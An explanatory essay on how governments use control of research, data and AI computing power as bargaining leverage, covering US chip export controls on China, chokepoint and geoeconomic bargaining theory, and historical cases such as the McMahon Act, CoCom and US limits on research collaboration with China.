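# Controlling access to research, data and computing power in technology competition

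## How control of access becomes bargaining leverage

Governments and companies control access to technology by deciding who may join a research project, use a data set or run advanced computing hardware. They may do this to influence where a capability develops, or to get something in return for access. Most current disputes are between the United States and China, but after the Second World War the United States used similar methods against the Soviet Union and, for a time, against its ally Britain. Economists and political scientists study these practices under the name of geoeconomics, the use of trade and financial ties to achieve foreign policy goals.

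A government whose country is home to a company that makes the best processors for artificial intelligence can refuse to let a rival buy them. This policy, called denial, gives up revenue to slow the rival down. Under conditional access, the government instead allows limited sales to approved buyers. The rival gains some capability, but the government can threaten to stop the sales. The United States has tried both. It barred its most advanced AI chips from China in October 2022, and late in 2025, as Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia export its older H200 processor to approved Chinese customers.

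A government's leverage is the concessions it can win by threatening to withdraw access, because the other side would lose more from being cut off than from conceding. Denial and leverage are different aims, though they often use the same legal instruments and officials often cite both to defend the same rule. A policy that serves one aim can undermine the other.

### Research, data and compute

The research that crosses borders consists of findings, methods, materials and the people who know how to use them. Data are records that others can analyse or feed into a model, such as genomes, location histories or readings from factory machines. Compute is the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. They can buy chips or rent time on chips in someone else's data centre, which is known as remote access.

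Anyone can copy a published finding for free, and its authors cannot take it back. Similarly, a buyer who has downloaded a million genomes still has them after the contract ends, and the seller cannot be sure the buyer deleted them. A threat to cut off research or data therefore applies only to what the other side does not yet have, such as next year's results or new records. Practical skill is a partial exception, because it moves with people and takes years to pass on. Computing power cannot be copied, and every new training run needs its own processor time. A customer who rents it loses access as soon as the provider closes the account, while one who owns chips keeps them but needs more as models grow and hardware ages.

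Chips are also easier to track than data or research. They are physical objects with serial numbers, and large clusters draw noticeable amounts of electricity, although resale through intermediaries can hide where the chips end up. Cloud providers can see how much computing each account uses, but not always who controls the account or what the computing is for. Data files can be copied and shared repeatedly without leaving a mark on the original. Papers and patents make research public, but seminar visits and conversations leave almost no record.

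Compute has few suppliers. Nvidia dominates the design of the processors that AI developers want, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Each is a chokepoint, a point in a supply chain or network where few suppliers exist and substitutes are slow or costly to build. Research has thousands of suppliers, though in some narrow specialities only a handful of laboratories matter. Data fall in between, because many companies hold browsing records while a national biobank may have no equivalent anywhere. A government that controls compute can therefore cut off access and later restore it, which a government that controls research mostly cannot do.

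### Hubs, and the cost of replacing them

The most influential account of why chokepoints arise and who gets to use them is *Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). It starts from networks, meaning nodes joined by ties. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections, because a service becomes more valuable with each extra user and because central firms see more and learn faster. Over time a few hubs carry most of the traffic, even if nobody plans it. For example, banks set up SWIFT, the cooperative through which they send one another payment instructions, to replace slow and insecure telex messages. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

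Farrell and Newman call the use of such control weaponized interdependence. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and learn about its adversaries' dealings. Farrell and Newman call this monitoring effect the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. The state can also limit or punish others' use of the hub, which is the chokepoint effect.

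To turn a central position in a network into leverage, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to act. Farrell and Newman test this by comparing financial messaging with internet communications. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both monitor and exclude others, as long as they agreed with one another. In internet communications, the United States could require American firms to hand over information but had no domestic institutions that would let it demand the exclusion of other states. Because its economy and army were the same in both cases, this is good evidence that size alone does not explain leverage. However, the article presents the two cases as a plausibility probe, and they cannot settle how general the pattern is.

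The account fits chips slightly less well than payments. Farrell and Newman set aside goods that many suppliers sell without any shared infrastructure, and they mention global supply chains only as a likely parallel. Advanced chips qualify because their production depends on so few firms, and less because users need to connect with one another. Licensing does, however, let the state monitor a rival's demand in detail. Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that the applications US chip companies filed between December 2025 and May 2026 covered 3.4 million AI chips for China, and the approvals listed quantities for each buyer.

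Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, earlier theorists of "complex interdependence", expected such advantages to fade. They argued that dependence in global networks tends to run in both directions, and that asymmetries would shrink as other actors filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman reply that established networks reinforce themselves and resist disruption in the short to medium term, though they concede that networks may change in the longer run. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly the advantages fade, which varies from one chokepoint to another.

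The underlying idea is older than the study of networks. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) to explain how Nazi Germany had gained power over its smaller neighbours through trade. Trade benefits both parties, though not always equally, and the party that would find it harder to replace the other is the dependent one. If a small country sells most of its harvest to one large buyer, the buyer can find another farm more easily than the country can find another market. Hirschman invented an index of trade concentration to measure this exposure. Economists still use a version of it, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, mostly to study competition between firms.

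Hirschman later questioned the 1945 argument in *Beyond asymmetry*, and argued that the weaker country has an advantage that trade figures miss. Its dependence matters a great deal to it and rather little to the stronger country, so it is likely to work harder to escape than the stronger country works to prevent it. This matters for judging how long a chokepoint will last.

### What a controller can demand

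Economists have since turned this reasoning into a bargaining model. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger describe a powerful country, which they call a hegemon, that makes take-it-or-leave-it offers to foreign firms and governments. The target has no legal duty to obey. It complies only if accepting the offer leaves it at least as well off as refusing, a condition that economists call the participation constraint. The constraint puts a ceiling on what the hegemon can ask:

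*maximum demand = value of access − value of the outside option*

A party's outside option is the best alternative it has if it refuses the terms and loses access. The demand can be for anything the target would rather not agree to, such as a payment, a higher price, a promise not to buy from a rival, or a political concession.

Suppose, for illustration, that access to advanced chips is worth 100 a year to a country and that its best alternative is worth 70. The controller can demand concessions worth up to 30 a year, because beyond that the country does better with the alternative. If the country then builds a substitute worth 85, the limit falls to 15, even though the controller's chips are as good as before. The table adds two variations on this example.

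| Illustrative situation | Value of access | Outside option | Most the controller can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Target has built a better substitute | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| Controller offers only a weaker chip | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Controller persuades other suppliers to refuse too | 100 | 50 | 50 |

By the same arithmetic, a target might pay for a substitute that it never intends to use. If the controller always demands the maximum, a target without a substitute keeps 70 after paying (100 minus 30), while a target with one in reserve keeps 85. The target should therefore be willing to spend up to 15 a year on building a substitute, even if it goes on buying the controller's chips. If the controller can instead bind itself never to ask for more than 10, the target keeps 90 with or without the substitute and has no reason to build it. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger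 (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, draw the same policy lesson that a hegemon can gain by credibly limiting its demands, because restraint dissuades others from expensive efforts to escape.

The published theory is richer than this subtraction. In the main version of *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, the hegemon's power comes from joint threats. Suppliers in several sectors agree that a customer who cheats one of them will lose all of them. The customer then has more reason to behave, so suppliers can safely trust it with larger orders, and it gains from joining the arrangement. The hegemon can claim part of the gain. The threat to cut off whoever refuses the terms, which comes closest to chip controls, appears there as an extension. It takes centre stage in a companion article, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*,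 which gives a formula for the target's loss when a hegemon stops selling:

*loss = β × 1/(σ − 1) × log(1/(1 − Ω))*

Here Ω is the share of the target's spending that goes on the goods under threat, σ measures how easily the target can replace one input with another, and β measures how strongly output responds to inputs. The formula holds when σ is above 1, which means the target can still produce something without the missing goods. For the same Ω, a target with σ of 1.5 loses eight times as much as a target with σ of 5.

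Leverage also depends on the controller's share of supply, and it rises faster as that share approaches 100 percent. When the formula is applied to a single market, with Ω as the controller's share, going from 15 to 25 percent raises the logarithm by about 0.13, while going from 85 to 95 percent raises it by about 1.1, nearly nine times as much. Clayton and colleagues explain in their essay on a volatile world that a target facing 95 percent control has almost no alternative and must accept the terms, whereas at 85 percent it has meaningful options and the leverage falls quickly. A rival supplier can therefore greatly reduce a hegemon's leverage even if it remains small and second-rate.

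Their example is Russia, which developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after Western sanctions in 2014. They think this helps explain why the much larger financial sanctions of 2022 had a rather muted effect. Russia also kept selling oil and gas to China and India, so the payment system is not the whole explanation. For chips, they used language models to read companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to US export controls by increasing domestic research and development. Executives have reasons to tell investors this, and spending on research does not guarantee a working substitute. Still, the response is in the direction the model predicts.

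A harder objection is that the example treats the target country as a single actor with one value for access. Frieden (2026), in *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics*, accepts the bargaining model but points out that threats have to change the balance of domestic politics before they can change a government's policy. If a country's military blocks the concession that the hegemon wants, general economic pain may achieve nothing, while an offer of military aid tied to the concession might work. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) makes a related criticism of structural theories, which explain why hub states have leverage but treat the target's response as a function of its place in the network and leave out its internal politics. For example, an AI company may value foreign processors at 100 while officials in its own capital, who would have to make the concession, see a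 cut-off as useful protection for domestic chipmakers.

### Why denial and leverage pull apart

The target also has to believe the threat, which is credible only if the controller would gain more than it would lose by carrying it out. A controller that cuts off a customer has to find another, perhaps at a lower price, and the firms that lose the sales will complain. Frieden notes that the goods a target needs most may also be the most profitable for the sanctioning country's exporters, and that sanctions are credible only if its government can withstand pressure from those who bear the cost. The target can also retaliate, as China has done by restricting rare earths.

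If a cut-off would also hurt the controller, the controller needs a reason to go ahead once the target has refused its demand. One possible reason is reputation. Clayton and colleagues observe in their 2025 article that a hegemon deals with many targets over time, so letting one off encourages others to defy it later. Another is denial. A government that already wants to slow a rival's AI industry benefits from the cut-off itself, which makes its threat credible.

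But such a government has the opposite difficulty, because targets believe its threat to cut off access but not its promise to maintain it. A target that expects to lose the chips eventually, whatever it concedes, has no reason to make concessions and will invest in substitutes instead. The government most determined to restrict access may therefore have the least leverage.

A controller cannot threaten a cut-off that it has already carried out. It can only offer to restore access, and that offer gives it leverage only if the measure is reversible and the target believes that restored access will last. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment that had broken an earlier sanctions settlement. ZTE soon halted its main operations. Within three months it had agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and replace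 its leadership, and the department lifted the ban. The deal worked because ZTE had no substitute ready and the department could end the ban as quickly as it had imposed it.

An offer to reopen sales loses value over time. In the illustration, reopening sales at once is worth 30 to the target, but reopening them after it has built its substitute is worth 15. Denial may still have achieved its aim, since the target went several years with 70 instead of 100 and remains 15 short. Whether that justified the lost revenue and the new competitor depends on how much those years mattered, which is more a question about the technology and military plans than about bargaining.

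When a threat to cut off access works, the target gives way and no cut-off follows. The cut-offs that do occur therefore disproportionately involve threats that failed or controllers that wanted to deny access all along. A poor record of concessions after actual cut-offs does not prove that leverage is weak.

### The legal tools

Most of the vocabulary for controls on compute and technical knowledge comes from American export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the main rules, the Export Administration Regulations. It works mainly through licences, which permit a particular item to be sent to a particular recipient, often with conditions on quantity or use. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its merits.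 BIS can move from denial to conditional access, or back again, by changing the review policy and leaving the control list as it is. This discretion makes licences useful for bargaining.

Some rules depend on who the recipient is. The Entity List names organisations that may receive controlled goods only under licence, and for many of them BIS applies a presumption of denial. Because BIS can add or remove names by administrative decision, a listing can serve as a punishment, a warning or something to trade away. Other rules depend on the recipient's country. Country Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China and Russia. Since October 2023 the chip rules have also covered companies headquartered in those countries, wherever they operate, so supplying controlled chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in a third country requires a licence too.

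If a company in California shows controlled chip-making technology to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen, US law treats the disclosure as an export to China, known as a deemed export, and may require a licence even though nothing is shipped. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States, and it exempts published information and the results of fundamental research, meaning work that scientists ordinarily publish and share. Universities depend heavily on that exemption. The rule is the main way export law affects research through the movement of people rather than goods.

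The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with US technology. A manufacturer in Taiwan needs a US licence to deliver a chip designed in Shenzhen, even if the chip never enters the United States, when the factory relies on specified American software or equipment and the rule covers the chip's destination or customer. Since nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, the rule gives Washington legal authority over a hub that lies mostly in other countries. A state can thus partly meet Farrell and Newman's condition of jurisdiction by writing its own rules, provided that foreign firms value its technology enough to comply.

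Regulators also need a way to decide which chips count as advanced. The main US measure is total processing performance, or TPP: a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits with which the chip represents each number. Nvidia's H100, the standard processor for training large models in 2023, can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

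*TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800*

Multiplying by bit length puts fast, low-precision arithmetic and slower, high-precision arithmetic on one scale. The H100 does roughly twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the product barely changes. If a chip's score differs between formats, the highest one counts. In October 2023 BIS set the main threshold for an advanced AI chip at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. TPP measures only arithmetic speed. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 and so the same TPP, although its memory delivers data over 40 percent faster, which makes it noticeably better at running large models.

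## The 1946 nuclear cut-off and the CoCom embargo

The chip controls are too recent to know how they will end, but two American controls from the early Cold War have ended. In 1946 Congress stopped the sharing of nuclear research with other countries, including Britain, a wartime partner. From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted exports of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee in Paris.

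### Britain and the McMahon Act

In 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed at Quebec to combine their countries' work on an atomic bomb and not to use it without each other's consent. About two dozen scientists from the British team went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapon. In September 1944 the two leaders initialled a note promising full collaboration after the war. Roosevelt died seven months later, and American officials could not find their copy. According to the UK Defence Journal, the British sent a photocopy, but officials including Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime project, still doubted it was genuine.

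Few members of Congress knew of either promise when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The Act made information about bomb design and the production of bomb material secret by default, and from 1 January 1947 it ended exchanges with every foreign government. A week later a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb.

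Britain would have wanted its own bomb even without the Act. The armed forces had asked for one the previous summer, and the government had already set up a nuclear research establishment at Harwell. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, also argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. But the Act ruled out a cheaper joint programme, so Britain had to build the whole industry itself, much as Europe and China later built satellite navigation systems to avoid depending on the American GPS.

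The delay came mostly from engineering. The scientists back from Los Alamos knew a good deal about how a plutonium bomb worked, but the Americans had kept them away from the reactors that made the plutonium. Britain had to design its own reactors, and the first started up in October 1950. The first British test followed in October 1952, three years after the first Soviet one. The Soviet Union got there sooner partly through spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos. Nobody can say how long the Act delayed Britain, because the country was also short of money, steel and engineers.

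The cut-off also had gaps. Automatic Ballpoint's *Underground Testing* (2010), a historical blog post, argues that close cooperation continued "underground" from 1946 to 1958 and that historians have exaggerated the break. This argument has some merit. In January 1948 Britain gave up its say over American use of the bomb and let the United States take two years' output of the Belgian Congo uranium ore that the two countries had been buying jointly. In return it received information in nine limited technical areas. Uranium was Britain's first source of leverage, but Britain gained little from it. American officials interpreted the nine areas narrowly, and Fuchs's arrest in February 1950 ended talks on a fuller partnership. In 1954 Congress let allies learn the size, weight and effects of American weapons for military planning, but not their design, which British scientists wanted most.

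Britain then built a hydrogen bomb. Its first attempt, in May 1957, fell well short of a megaton, the explosive force of a million tons of TNT, but tests in November 1957 and April 1958 passed that mark. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which alarmed Washington about Soviet science. Eisenhower, who already thought the McMahon Act a mistake, promised the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he would ask Congress to change it. In the summer of 1958 Congress amended the law to allow the exchange of design information, but only with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own weapons. Only Britain qualified. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* describes years of discussions and negotiations before the signing.

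Under the amendment, Britain could get help only after showing that it could manage without it. By 1958 its alternative to American help was its own working arsenal, and the United States had little left to deny. Britain's leverage did not come only from its weapons capability, though, because Eisenhower made his promise before Britain's first megaton test. Sputnik had made him want to pool scientific effort with allies, and Britain also offered bases for American bombers and missiles. He could not have traded access for these things earlier on his own authority, because Congress had written the ban into law. The Commerce Department, by contrast, could end the ZTE ban by itself.

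Disarmament Diplomacy explains that under the agreement, each country shares classified information to improve the other's ability to design and make nuclear weapons. British engineers soon adopted an American warhead design, and in the 1960s Britain bought American Polaris missiles for its submarines. The savings from using American technology gave the United States back some of the leverage it had lost, since another cut-off would now have hurt Britain more. Cooperation has risen and fallen since then, according to *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024), but in 2024 the two governments moved to make the agreement permanent.

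### CoCom's lists and its unanimity rule

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. West Germany joined that year, and Japan and most of the remaining NATO countries had joined by 1953. CoCom had no treaty and probably no written agreement, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment (1979). Member governments applied its decisions through their own export laws. Some of them valued CoCom's secrecy because an open debate at home might have forced them to leave.

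The committee kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear materials and industrial goods. Most disputes were over the industrial list, because it covered items with both civilian and military uses, such as jet engines and computers. Members could sell some of these items in limited quantities, and others freely as long as they kept track of how the buyer used them. The strictest part of the list was an embargo, and a firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to ask its government to seek an exception from the committee in Paris.

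Every member had to agree to an exception or a new control, so a strict government could block a sale and a lenient one could stop the list from growing. In practice members approved most sales. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. American firms submitted over a third of the requests that year, largely because they led the world in computers, which made up well over half the value of approved exceptions. A government could defy the committee by invoking its national interest, but governments did so only about a dozen times in thirty years.

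At first, Washington's influence over its allies came from aid. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was worth almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act of 1951, countries that sold restricted goods to the Soviet bloc risked losing American aid, though no president ever cut it off. By 1955 that trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid. The members still kept CoCom going for almost forty more years, which suggests they wanted an embargo for their own security. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom was necessary, and complained mainly about American delays.

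The United States also controlled re-exports of its equipment, which no other member did. A French company that wanted to resell controlled American equipment to Moscow needed a licence from Washington as well as CoCom's approval.

### Conditions on computers

CoCom first restricted computer sales to communist countries in 1958 (Gong, 2025, *Computers for China*). Officials graded the machines by processing data rate, roughly as regulators now grade chips by TPP. In 1974, President Nixon raised the limit for simplified American licensing from 8 to 32 million bits a second (White House, 1974, *National Security Decision Memorandum 247*). Above that limit, officials judged each sale separately and allowed only "demonstrably peaceful applications". Nixon kept the restrictions on the knowledge and equipment needed to make computers.

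Western governments attached conditions to sales of powerful computers, and these continued to apply after delivery. According to Hansard (1971), the record of the British parliament, the United States withdrew its objection in 1971 to the sale of two British computers, worth over £5 million, to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov, and the contract was to include safeguards. Under such safeguards, Western inspectors based in the Soviet Union could visit the machines and reduce a system's power if it exceeded what the approved purpose required (Leese, 2023). Such access was unusual in a closed country. In 1974 American officials asked the Pentagon whether safeguards could work for three more large systems. According to the Department of Defense's *INTOURIST Reservation System* (1975), one of these was an IBM booking system for the Soviet travel agency.

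Washington considered other machines too powerful to export under any conditions. Time reported that the Carter administration refused a licence for the Cyber 76, a very fast computer from the American company Control Data. In 1990, with the Cold War nearly over, Control Data finally got permission to ship six mainframes to the Soviet Union for analysing the safety of nuclear reactors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets* (1990), the company said they were the most powerful computers the West had ever sent there.

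Carter also tried to use computers as leverage. In July 1978, when Soviet courts were trying dissidents, he refused the American company Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision in April 1979, but the contract went to a French firm. The best known of the dissidents, Anatoly Shcharansky, stayed in prison until 1986. CoCom could block a computer sale when its members agreed on the military risk, but it was a poor tool for winning political concessions because an ally that did not share the aim could make the sale.

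### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned arms manufacturer Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling machines that CoCom's rules prohibited. A Leningrad shipyard used them to cut quieter submarine propellers. The American Foreign Service Association's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* puts the value of the machine tools at $17 million, which is tiny compared with the cost of tracking submarines that had become harder for NATO to hear.

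The machines' effect is less certain than the scandal suggested. Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, and an American spy ring had told Moscow how easily the US Navy could follow them. The sale nevertheless caused an outcry when it became public in 1987, and in 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years. Galeev and Sastry observe in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that other serious diversions, including one of advanced American computers in 1983, drew no comparable response. They think rivalry with Japan's technology industry partly explains the severity of the response to Toshiba Machine.

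Toshiba at first refused the Soviet order. It reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar machines, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025, *Texas National Security Review*). The French government later defended those sales, saying the machines were only "slightly above" the limit. When a company believes that its competitors are ignoring a rule, it has little reason to comply, since they would get the business instead.

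### Three lessons, and the case for the embargo

Lind and Mastanduno use CoCom to argue that the current controls on China will disappoint their supporters. One lesson they draw is that narrow controls expand, because civilian and military technology overlap, presidents turn to export bans in a crisis, and politicians gain by accusing one another of weakness. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington pressed its allies to restrict even ordinary personal computers.

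CoCom's list did not grow steadily. The Office of Technology Assessment's study includes an estimate that it rose from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then fell to 118 by July 1958 and was at 149 in 1976. Item counts don't measure how broad each item was, but the fall is large, and pressure from European members helped cause it. In 1984 the members freed most personal computers from the embargo and raised the computer limit to 48, but extended the embargo to the designs needed to make computers, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc* (1984). Steady growth better describes Washington's own rules than those of CoCom, where every ally had a veto.

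Whether the cost of the controls was acceptable also depends on how broad they were. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, argued in 1985 that preserving the West's lead mattered far more than the "relatively small" loss of exports. Direct sales to the Soviet bloc were indeed small, with American companies selling it only $13 million worth of computers and $2 million of semiconductor devices in 1983. But a committee of experts found in 1988, according to *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology*, that the controls mainly hurt American companies selling components to European and Asian computer makers, who faced extensive paperwork if they wanted to resell the finished product. The Heritage argument leaves out the sales lost in these friendly countries.

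Lind and Mastanduno also argue that CoCom failed to keep important technology out, and that the Soviet Union lagged because its economy could not use what it obtained. A senior CIA official said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had gathered about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Much of this technology went to waste. Galeev and Sastry found that a truck factory, military plants, the state travel agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee would all pursue the same IBM computer. Factory managers had production quotas to meet and little reason to risk new methods. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, add that the technology gap did not close when the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them again ten years later. They report that even studies designed to find an effect of the controls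 found no substantial evidence of one.

Galeev and Sastry nevertheless conclude that the embargo worked. Leese agrees, and quotes Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, who told an American visitor in 1983 that his country could not match the quality of American arms "for a generation or two" because it lacked computers. But Ogarkov blamed a society that could not let its citizens have computers, and said that catching up would take an economic revolution, so his remark is better evidence that the gap existed than that the embargo contributed to it.

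A Pentagon calculation offers more support for the embargo. Using documents from a KGB defector, the Defense Department estimated that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. If that is right, Soviet engineers could use a good deal of what they obtained, and better enforcement would have preserved more of the lead. The department wanted stricter controls, so it had reason to emphasise the damage. Still, an official who had run its export controls estimated in 1978 that they contributed to a lead of two to five years in electronics, and the economist Philip Hanson, in a detailed study, judged that the embargo "probably" slowed Soviet military progress. CoCom most likely added a few years to a gap that the Soviet system had mostly created.

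The two causes also reinforced each other. Cappiello concludes in *Minding the Gap*, a thesis on the 1960s, that policies on both sides maintained and widened the gap. By then Soviet planners had chosen to rely on foreign computers and copy an IBM design, and Leese argues that they cut back their own development because the West seemed willing to sell. When Washington tightened controls after 1979, they had fewer original designs to fall back on. Britain, which lost access all at once in 1947, concentrated on a complete programme of its own. Partial access may therefore have left the Soviet Union more vulnerable to being cut off later than an early, total ban would have.

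Controls can also damage alliances. When Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan imposed sanctions on equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe, and in 1982 he extended them to European companies using American technology. European governments told their firms to honour their contracts, and Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's closest allies, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." Reagan lifted the sanctions that November. Less than two years later, the same governments agreed in CoCom to ban exports of computer-making technology, which until then only the United States had tightly controlled. They had opposed American jurisdiction over their companies and the use of trade to punish Soviet conduct in Poland, but they still supported an embargo on goods of clear military value.

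Lind and Mastanduno reply that even this much cooperation depended on conditions that today's chip controls lack. CoCom's members feared the Soviet Union, and trade with its bloc was at most 10 percent of their total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of several countries that make chips or chip-making equipment. The members dissolved CoCom in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, includes Russia and lets each government decide its own exports, so no member can veto another's sale.

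## US limits on research collaboration with China

The Reagan administration pressed its CoCom allies to keep computer technology from the Soviet Union, and it also had to decide how much American university research Soviet scientists could see. In August 1982 the Defense Department made researchers withdraw about a hundred papers from an optics conference in San Diego. A month later a National Academy of Sciences panel, chaired by the physicist Dale Corson, concluded that universities accounted for very little of the technology reaching Moscow. The panel thought staying ahead in research would protect the country better than secrecy, which would slow American scientists as well as Soviet ones.

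Reagan largely accepted this advice in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985. The directive leaves the results of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and an agency that thinks some of that research is too dangerous to share is supposed to classify it. The directive is still in force, according to the legal publisher Mondaq.

The deemed-export rules exempt research whose results the researchers are free to publish. Under this exemption, a Chinese doctoral student in Ohio can help develop a new semiconductor material without a licence, even if the technology would normally need one. A research group loses the exemption if it accepts secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. The exemption covers only knowledge that comes out of the research, so a company's confidential chip designs remain controlled even in a university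 laboratory.

Since 2011 the US government has mostly left these rules unchanged and instead attached conditions to federal funding. American scientists remain free to publish, but the government increasingly decides whom they may work with while it funds them.

### NASA, the China Initiative and the NIH

Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, put the Wolf Amendment into a 2011 spending law. It bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress authorises it or the agency obtains a security certification. Congress has renewed the amendment every year since. It does not cover multilateral projects, although NASA staff have sometimes behaved as if it did. In 2013 they turned Chinese astronomers away from a conference on distant planets, and reversed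 the decision only after American scientists threatened a boycott and Wolf wrote that the law did not require the exclusion.

The amendment kept China away from American space projects, but China has had crews on its own space station since 2021. Like Britain with its bomb, China had wanted its own programme before it was excluded, and Beijing approved its plan for a station in 1992. China also now has Moon rocks that American scientists want to study. Its Chang'e-5 probe brought them back in 2020, and they are much younger than the Apollo samples. In 2025 China's space agency lent some of them to laboratories in six countries, including two in the United States.

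In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for China's benefit. Many of its academic cases concerned information that scientists had left off grant forms. In December 2021 journalists at *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases with 148 defendants, 130 of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, stood trial on charges of hiding a post at a Beijing university from NASA. The post would have put Hu's NASA grant in breach of the Wolf Amendment. A judge acquitted Hu in 2021, finding no evidence of a plan to defraud NASA.

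One of the stronger cases under the US Justice Department's China Initiative was against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist. A jury convicted him of lying about his contract with a Chinese talent programme, which offered up to $50,000 a month and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory in Wuhan. The department ended the initiative in February 2022, when the official in charge said it had created a perception of bias against people of Chinese descent. The House voted to revive it in 2024, but the bill did not become law.

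The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, affected far more scientists without going to court. From 2018 it wrote to universities about researchers it suspected of hiding foreign grants, jobs or laboratories. Jeffrey Mervis reported in *Science* in 2023 that the agency had raised concerns about 246 scientists, of whom 103 had lost their jobs. China was the country at issue in 91 percent of the cases, and 81 percent of the scientists identified as Asian. The NIH could not dismiss anyone itself, but it could stop a university's grants, and no university had another funder of that size.

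### The 2026 measures

In 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in most fields outside medicine, began reviewing sensitive proposals individually and looking for safeguards that would let them proceed. It gave up this approach for many Chinese partners on 8 July 2026, announcing in a letter to researchers, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, that safeguards were not sufficient when a partner was on one of the government's restricted-party lists.

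Under the planned ban, nobody could use NSF money for research with a listed institution or its employees. During a grant, the senior people on it could not hold a position at such an institution or take research funding from it. They and their university would have to certify this when they applied. Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) warns of liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its loss from those who make false statements to obtain federal money.

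Reports disagree about how much of Chinese science the ban would reach. SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026) quotes a report that it covers nearly all Chinese research institutions. The lists name hundreds of them, including Nanjing University and the University of Science and Technology of China. However, the Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *美國家科學基金新規 可能大範圍衝擊中美學術合作* that Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang universities, which are among the strongest in China, were not on the lists in July. "Nearly all" is therefore an exaggeration, although any of the five could be added later.

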